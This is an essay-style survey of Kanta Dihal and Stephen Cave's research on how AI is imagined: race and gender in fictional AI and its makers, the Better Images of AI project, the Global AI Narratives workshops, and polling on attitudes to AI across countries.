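Their example is *Ex Machina*, in which an engineer builds a series of female androids. A White actress plays Ava, the final model, who is eloquent and clever enough to talk her way to freedom. Kyoko, an earlier model who looks East Asian, cannot speak and is there to serve drinks and provide sex. The engineer's guest nevertheless takes her for a human being, because the silent, available Asian woman is such a familiar stereotype. An even earlier model, Jasmine, is Black and appears without a head.

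The reply is easier to defend than the 2020 paper, partly because it makes a different claim. In the 2020 paper, Cave and Dihal argued that people imagine AI as White because they imagine it as intelligent and powerful. In the reply, a feeble or stupid White machine no longer counts against them, and their case depends on non-White machines getting a narrow range of roles. Someone could count those roles, but neither side did. Their disagreement over the Terminator shows how much the dispute depends on interpretation. Park sees Schwarzenegger's muscular android as a "dark" savage who threatens White humanity, while Cave and Dihal see the same muscles as a sign of the White mind's mastery over the body.

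The exchange led Cave and Dihal to what they call the diversity dilemma, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. It arises because people imagine AI as both brilliant and a servant. If designers keep making machines White, they continue to associate intelligence and power with White people and to exclude everyone else. But designers who give machines other races while still casting them as servants risk, in Sparrow's words, "reproducing and reinforcing traditional racist ideas about race and servitude".

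Sparrow advises against giving machines a race, or even a human appearance. Cave and Dihal see a drawback, because human features often help people to trust a machine. They cite an experiment by Liao and He in which users felt closer to a chatbot whose avatar shared their race, especially if they were Black. This closeness is a benefit only if the chatbot deserves their trust.

Cave and Dihal find two other solutions in popular culture. A story can attack the stereotype, as *Westworld* does when Maeve, a Black android whose owners made her a brothel madam, leads the other androids to freedom. It can also give a non-White actor the kind of part that usually goes to a White one. In *Outside the Wire* (2021), Anthony Mackie plays an android soldier who is clever and morally complex.

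These solutions suit storytellers better than manufacturers. A commercial voice assistant has to take orders, whatever its accent, and cannot rebel as a fictional AI can. Manufacturers therefore still face the dilemma unless they follow Sparrow's advice or let users choose the avatar, as in Liao and He's experiment.

Machines made for intimacy, which belong to the framework's pair of gratification and alienation, raise the problem acutely because the buyer chooses a body as well as a servant. Dihal's publication list at Imperial College London includes a short essay with Cave on this subject, "Roxanne, or Companion Robots and Hierarchies of the Human", in the book *The Love Makers* (2021). The title echoes the end of *The Whiteness of AI*, where they describe images of AI as "avatars of a particular rank within the hierarchy of the human".

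### The fictional scientists who make AI

Cave and Dihal next worked with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney on a report about film characters who create AI, *Who Makes AI?* (2023). They assembled 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. They found AI in 142 of these, and 86 of those showed or mentioned its makers, 116 in all. Nine of the makers (8%) were female. The total includes some unusual cases, such as nine corporations run by men and a female emoji who runs a company. Among the human makers alone, 7 of 95 (about 7%) were women.

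The work on Whiteness lacked a count like this, and researchers could use the same 142 films to count the machines by race.

The authors compare their 8% with the 22% of real AI professionals who are women. This is slightly unfair to recent films, because the 22% is a modern figure and the films cover a century. The earliest female maker is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), so the share since then must be higher than 8%.

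Thirty-eight of the makers are geniuses, all but one of them male. Tony Stark in the *Iron Man* and *Avengers* films, for example, built an engine at six and solves time travel in one night. Corporations produce the AI in 32 films and military organisations in 10. In 19 films, a man creates humanlike AI to satisfy a personal desire, such as replacing someone he has lost, having an ideal lover or copying himself. The researchers discuss these men in terms of a "God complex" or "womb envy".

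The few women tend to have lower status. In *Transcendence*, Evelyn Caster is an AI researcher, but at a public lecture she appears on stage only to introduce her husband. She later sacrifices herself to shut down the AI that he has become. The report lists three women who sacrifice their lives or are sacrificed by the plot, and Caster is not among them. A post about the study by Cave and colleagues includes her, for a total of four. Because there are only nine women, adding her raises the share by 11 percentage points. The four researchers also discuss the findings in a book chapter, "Shuri in the Sea of Dudes", named after the young inventor in Marvel's films, who is also one of the nine.

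The researchers counted characters and did not measure anyone's choices, so the study does not show that these films keep women out of AI. Cave and colleagues write in the post that the films are "likely to be discouraging women", and Dihal told the University of Cambridge that the stereotypes the films amplify "help dictate who is suited to a career in AI". They have to rely on other studies for evidence of this effect. In one, 63% of women working in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was their role model. That figure leaves out anyone whom films put off, as do AI researchers' fond memories of science fiction.

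More recent experiments make an effect on careers more plausible but suggest a different cause. Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, ran four studies with 1,680 participants. Three of the studies advertised hypothetical jobs. Women were more interested in jobs with more female employees, and this mattered more to them than messages about ability. That suggests the number of women in a field may matter more than its reputation for genius. Participants also knew the balance of men and women in many real occupations, so women who already know that most people in AI are men may not learn much from seeing it in a film.

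### Better Images of AI

Dihal has also tried to change how people illustrate AI. Better Images of AI, a free online picture library run by the British non-profit We and AI, opened in December 2021. Dihal contributed mainly to the research behind its guide. In 2022 the project held four round tables and four workshops, where more than 100 people from technology, the media, education and the arts discussed what was wrong with existing pictures and what might replace them. The guide, *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023), turned the results into advice for anyone who makes or chooses pictures of AI.

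Dihal and Duarte object that a white robot associates intelligence with being White and makes it seem that AI acts independently, which hides the people responsible for it. A glowing brain suggests that software can do anything a brain can. Streams of falling code recall the *Matrix* films, in which AI enslaves humanity, and look like gibberish to anyone who misses the reference. They also advise against the colour blue, White men in suits and robot versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. A Nigerian researcher at one round table had tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI, and could think of nothing "beyond brains and neurons and blue".

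According to the guide, a better picture shows only what a system can do, shows people working with AI, and fits the technology under discussion. Sometimes it need not show AI at all, so an article about AI in farming can use a picture of a farm. For illustrations, this is effectively Sparrow's solution to the diversity dilemma. The objection about trust hardly applies, because people don't have to confide in an illustration.

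The guide draws on the opinions of people who work with these images. Dihal and Duarte did not test whether readers understand AI better after seeing a picture of a farm than after seeing one of a robot. Some of the advice is also out of date. They warned that pictures of robots solving difficult maths problems on a blackboard encourage unrealistic expectations, and described AI technologies as "highly specialised". AI systems now solve such problems, so only the robot in that picture is still misleading.

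Some organisations have used the library and guide, mostly those that already cared about the problem. AI4Media, a European research network, commissioned three artists and held an open call, which together added 14 pictures to the library. AIxDesign's *Archival Images of AI* (2024), a playbook on alternative images, cites the guide, and the Scottish AI Playbook's *Better images of AI* directs readers to the library.

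The evidence from newsrooms is thinner. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem said that the *Guardian* "sometimes seems to be using" the library's images, and the institute illustrated the interview with two of them. But Mustaklem found nothing in the library that suited a healthcare client of hers. She also pointed out that image generators have been trained on the old pictures. When the interviewer asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

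## How AI is imagined outside the English-speaking West

Cave and Dihal limited their four hopes and fears to English-language Western stories, and the Royal Society's 2018 report had much the same limit, as its authors acknowledged. Dihal told Research Comms that this narrowness led her to look at other regions. Hollywood was exporting its films to countries that were also importing AI technology, and audiences there might already have much older ideas about intelligent machines. Dihal expected misconceptions where the two sets of ideas clashed, and she wanted to learn which stories people in each region already knew.

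### The Global AI Narratives project

Dihal was principal investigator of the Global AI Narratives project from 2018 to 2022. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the project's funders as the Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of the AI company now called Google DeepMind. According to its grant record, *Global AI Narratives*, the Templeton foundation gave $229,960 for ten regional workshops, each of which was to produce a report for policymakers and the media. The Centre eventually organised twenty workshops, some online.

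The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* describes the organisers' plan for workshops of a day or two in each region, where artists, anthropologists, philosophers, media scholars and AI researchers would present "their cultures' narratives" about AI. The resulting book covers Europe, the Americas and the Pacific, Africa, the Middle East, and South, East and Southeast Asia, and includes chapters by academics at the American University in Cairo and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

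The grant record also states that public perceptions "will largely determine" how people develop, use and regulate AI in different places. This is a stronger version of the claim that stories shape policy. The workshops could not test it because they collected stories but did not measure their effects.

### *Imagining AI*

Cave and Dihal edited the resulting book, *Imagining AI* (2023). They write in the introduction that AI "was a cultural phenomenon long before it was a technological one". People imagined intelligent machines under different religions, philosophies and economic systems, so there is no reason to expect that they all imagined the same thing. Yet Hollywood now dominates how people see AI, well beyond the English-speaking countries, and a mostly white, male and American elite shapes much of the technology. The editors want to draw attention to the other visions of AI, along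 with the new ones that arise when people mix local stories with imported ones.

Cave, Dihal and five co-authors compare the words for AI in several groups of languages. Such words can carry different associations. For example, the ordinary Chinese word for robot, *jiqiren*, literally means "machine person" and lacks the link to forced labour that "robot" has.

The other 23 chapters each deal with a region, a country or a single writer. Six are on Europe and four on China, while Africa, the Middle East and South Asia share four. One chapter, which Dihal co-wrote, covers the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. This is an odd balance for a project meant to collect stories from "traditionally underrepresented regions".

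Eleonora Lima's chapter is about *Ranxerox*, an Italian comic strip that ran from 1978 to 1986 and whose hero is a violent android built from photocopier parts. In *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, their review of the book, Ho and Hoang (2024) summarise her view that the android's mixture of materials makes him, in her words, "the perfect representation of the heterogeneous collective" behind the Movement of 1977, a radical youth movement that rejected middle-class values. He is neither a faithful servant nor a rebel against humanity, so he does not fit well into the pair of dominance and uprising.

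But if Ranxerox stands for young Italian radicals, the comic may reveal more about Italian politics than about Italian views of AI. Hermann raised this objection to the use of science fiction in general, and it is stronger here because the book aims to find out how people outside the English-speaking West see intelligent machines.

### Friendly robots in Japan

Dihal told Research Comms that she had found the greatest difference in Japan, where stories throughout the twentieth century were much more positive about AI. Her examples were Doraemon, a robot cat from the future, and Astro Boy, a robot boy whom she called "very much the opposite of the Terminator". She thought this history had made it easier for people in Japan to accept robots that care for the elderly.

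Both characters are friendly, but Astro Boy's story is darker than this suggests. In Osamu Tezuka's comic, a scientist builds him to replace a son who died in a car accident, then sells him to a circus because he does not grow. The opening closely resembles the tale of Descartes and his mechanical daughter, and the series often depicts people's cruelty to robots.

Japanese engineers also had to work to make robots likeable. In the 1920s Makoto Nishimura deliberately gave his mechanical man, Gakutensoku, a gentle manner. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described the "uncanny valley", the unease that people feel when a machine looks almost human, and his account suggests that his compatriots did not simply love robots.

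In the book's chapter on Japan, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White treat the friendly robot as something that engineers produce. They write about artificial emotional intelligence, technology that recognises, records or performs emotions. Japanese engineers use it to give machines a sense of *kokoro*, or heart. White describes some of the results in Anthropology News, including Palro, which Fujisoft sells as a conversation partner for elderly people, and Sony's robot dog aibo, whose name plays on the Japanese word for "partner".

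Katsuno and White argue that this emphasis on heart is political as well as technical, because it lets engineers present Japanese robotics as distinct from robotics elsewhere. In an earlier essay, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022), they describe how engineers turn cultural assumptions about what emotions are into software and hardware. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has also questioned the idea that Japan is a naturally robot-loving country.

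Friendly robots are prominent in Japanese popular culture, as is commonly believed, but enthusiasm for them is something engineers and companies cultivate rather than a national temperament. Dihal also gave Research Comms a demographic and economic explanation. Japan has an ageing population and needs carers, while people in India have more reason to worry about losing their jobs to machines. Stories about helpful robots may still make care robots more welcome in a country that needs them, and Dihal claimed little more than that.

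### The decolonial argument

Dihal has also been the development lead of a project called Decolonizing AI, according to a biography from The Portobello Bookshop. Decolonial critics try to expose and undo ideas and power relations inherited from colonial rule. Their argument about AI starts from the fact that a few companies, most of them American, build systems that people use everywhere. The designers' ideas about what intelligence is and which problems machines should solve spread with these products. Designers who assume their ideas are universal will not notice that other people have different ones, or will see those people as backward.

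In her chapter "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that technology companies now gain a hold comparable to the one colonial powers took by force, by supplying systems that people come to depend on. Her evidence comes from business rather than fiction. For example, a digital lender may present its loans as a way to help the poor while the values built into its software deepen existing injustices. She also writes about technology hubs nicknamed "Sheba Valley" in Addis Ababa, "Yabacon Valley" in Lagos and "Silicon Savannah" in Nairobi. The names are a small piece of evidence for her argument, since all three are modelled on Silicon Valley.

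Ho and Hoang, who work in Vietnam, worry instead that the spread of Western stories could change or even eliminate other societies' original ideas about AI, until only one or two perspectives remain. They give no example of an idea that has disappeared this way, and one story they mention suggests that Western influence can also produce new ideas. In "The Rooster Prince", which plainly owes something to Asimov's three laws, the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu gives robots three laws that require them to observe propriety, a central virtue in Confucian thought. Doraemon's popularity across Asia also shows that Hollywood is not the only source of stories that spread between countries.

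The editors' remedy is to collect a wider range of visions of AI and bring them to the attention of people who build and regulate it. Noelani Arista's chapter on Hawaii concerns Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. These remedies address different problems. More varied stories might lead a designer to ask better questions, but they would not give a borrower in Nairobi any power over the company that holds her data. Birhane's complaint is mainly about ownership and control, so engineers reading *Imagining AI* would not resolve it.

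Dihal later led the Cambridge side of Desirable Digitalisation, a collaboration that studies intercultural perspectives on AI and fundamental rights. Its first conference, in 2023, was about how an intercultural approach to ethics could inform the design and regulation of AI. More than 100 people attended in person and over 500 online, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Many Worlds of AI Conference*.

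### Competing imaginaries within one country

Asking scholars to present their cultures' narratives assumes that a culture has narratives one scholar can present. Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng give reasons to doubt this in their 2025 comparison of the United States, China and Germany. They interviewed 40 people from industry, government, universities, the media and campaign groups. Kessler, Mahl and colleagues write in *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the results challenge "the notion of monolithic national AI perceptions".

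Richter and her co-authors identified three main imaginaries in each country. The American government and technology companies promoted the idea of a race for global dominance. American academics, journalists and campaigners preferred to call AI a tool, and one interviewee said that AI, like a hammer, does nothing by itself. German academics held much the same view, so American academics were closer to them on this point than to the American government.

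The idea of a race and the fear of falling behind appeared in all three countries. Some Chinese interviewees complained of a restless technology industry that chases quick profits, and doubted that China could make its own advanced chips. But the researchers could not interview journalists or campaigners in China, so they may have missed some of the disagreement there.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act, which found that different groups had conflicting ideas about what AI is and how far the law should direct it.

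Interviewees' views of the AI race still differed by nationality. Germans linked it to European independence and well-regulated innovation, while Americans linked it to staying in first place. But "the German imaginary" is at best shorthand for the most influential view in Germany at the time.

A book of case studies cannot settle which view that is. One well-documented exception is enough to refute the claim that everyone imagines AI as Hollywood does, but case studies cannot show how common such exceptions are. The chapters also draw on very different material. The one on Italy is about a comic strip and the one on South Korea is about policy, so a contrast between the two countries might only reflect the difference between comics and government documents. The contributors also had a reason to choose works that differ from Hollywood's, because the editors were looking for alternatives.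 For a fairer comparison, researchers could sort each country's most popular films about intelligent machines by the same hopes and fears.

Some readers have drawn broader conclusions than this evidence allows. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) cites Cave and co-authors for the point that the idea of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal. It then contrasts Western views of intelligence with "many non-Western traditions" in which powerful non-human agents belong to a web of mutual obligations. This replaces one generalisation with another. The separate chapters on Chile, Singapore and Bengal in *Imagining AI* are a good argument against putting everyone outside the West in a single category.

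### Why attitudes differ between countries

Opinion polls do show regional differences. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to feel excited about products that use it. Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous.

This roughly fits the idea that decades of films about robot uprisings frightened Western audiences, but Cave and Dihal also hold that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI far beyond the West. Latin Americans have been watching the *Terminator* films for as long as Europeans have, yet they are among those enthusiastic about AI. Local stories might have counteracted the imported ones, but that claim would need evidence.

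Other explanations have more data behind them. Ipsos reported in the previous year's survey, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, that excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) suggests a political factor, since people in the Southeast Asian countries most optimistic about AI also trust their own governments most to regulate it. Experience may matter too. One person Richter and her co-authors interviewed in China said that the technology's everyday convenience outweighed any need to imagine what might happen to one's data.

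All of these are correlations or opinions, and with only about thirty countries, the effects of wealth, politics and average age are hard to separate. Still, pollsters have measured economic outlook and trust in government in many countries. No one has comparably measured which AI stories people know, so the claim that stories explain the differences remains untested. A survey could test it by asking people in each country which AI stories they know and how nervous AI makes them, and checking whether those who know the frightening stories are more nervous than others in the same country.

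The size of the regional gap is uncertain as well. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries where fewer people have internet access, its respondents tend to be more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people may well be keener on AI. Question wording also affects the result. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately and gets almost equal numbers for both. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 study of 25 countries, respondents had to weigh one feeling against the other, and more were concerned than excited.

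Ipsos found that many people were both excited and nervous about AI, which fits Cave and Dihal's view that hopes and fears about AI belong together. But Ipsos asked about AI in general, so the result does not show that a particular hope comes with its matching fear.

### Reception among scholars and public bodies

In their review, Ho and Hoang call the book a successful attempt to promote a plurality of views and think it deserves readers from many fields, but they do not ask whether its chapters can be compared.

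Other researchers often cite the hopes and fears Cave and Dihal identified as a starting point. Bareis (2026) does so in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of the hype around ChatGPT, but he explains the stories' origin differently. Citing Natale and Ballatore, he traces them to AI experts in the early 1950s, whose predictions the public then repeated. The Royal Society report put more weight on fiction's influence on the public and researchers. Both could be true, since the experts of the 1950s had read science fiction too. But if Bareis is right, changing what novelists and film-makers produce will have a limited effect while company heads keep making the same predictions.

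Kanta Dihal says on her website that she has advised the United Nations, the G20, the House of Lords and the World Economic Forum, among others, about how people portray and see AI. She does not say there what she recommended to any of them.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, hosts 2018 slides on Global AI Narratives that name Dihal and Claire Craig of the Royal Society. The slides quote the House of Lords committee on AI, which praised the Leverhulme Centre as an "excellent" example of AI specialists working with people from other disciplines. The quotation does not mention stories about AI. The University of Cambridge lists UNESCO and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing as collaborators on the earlier AI Narratives project and says the project alerted policymakers to the influence of narratives. It does not identify any law, policy or product that changed as a result.
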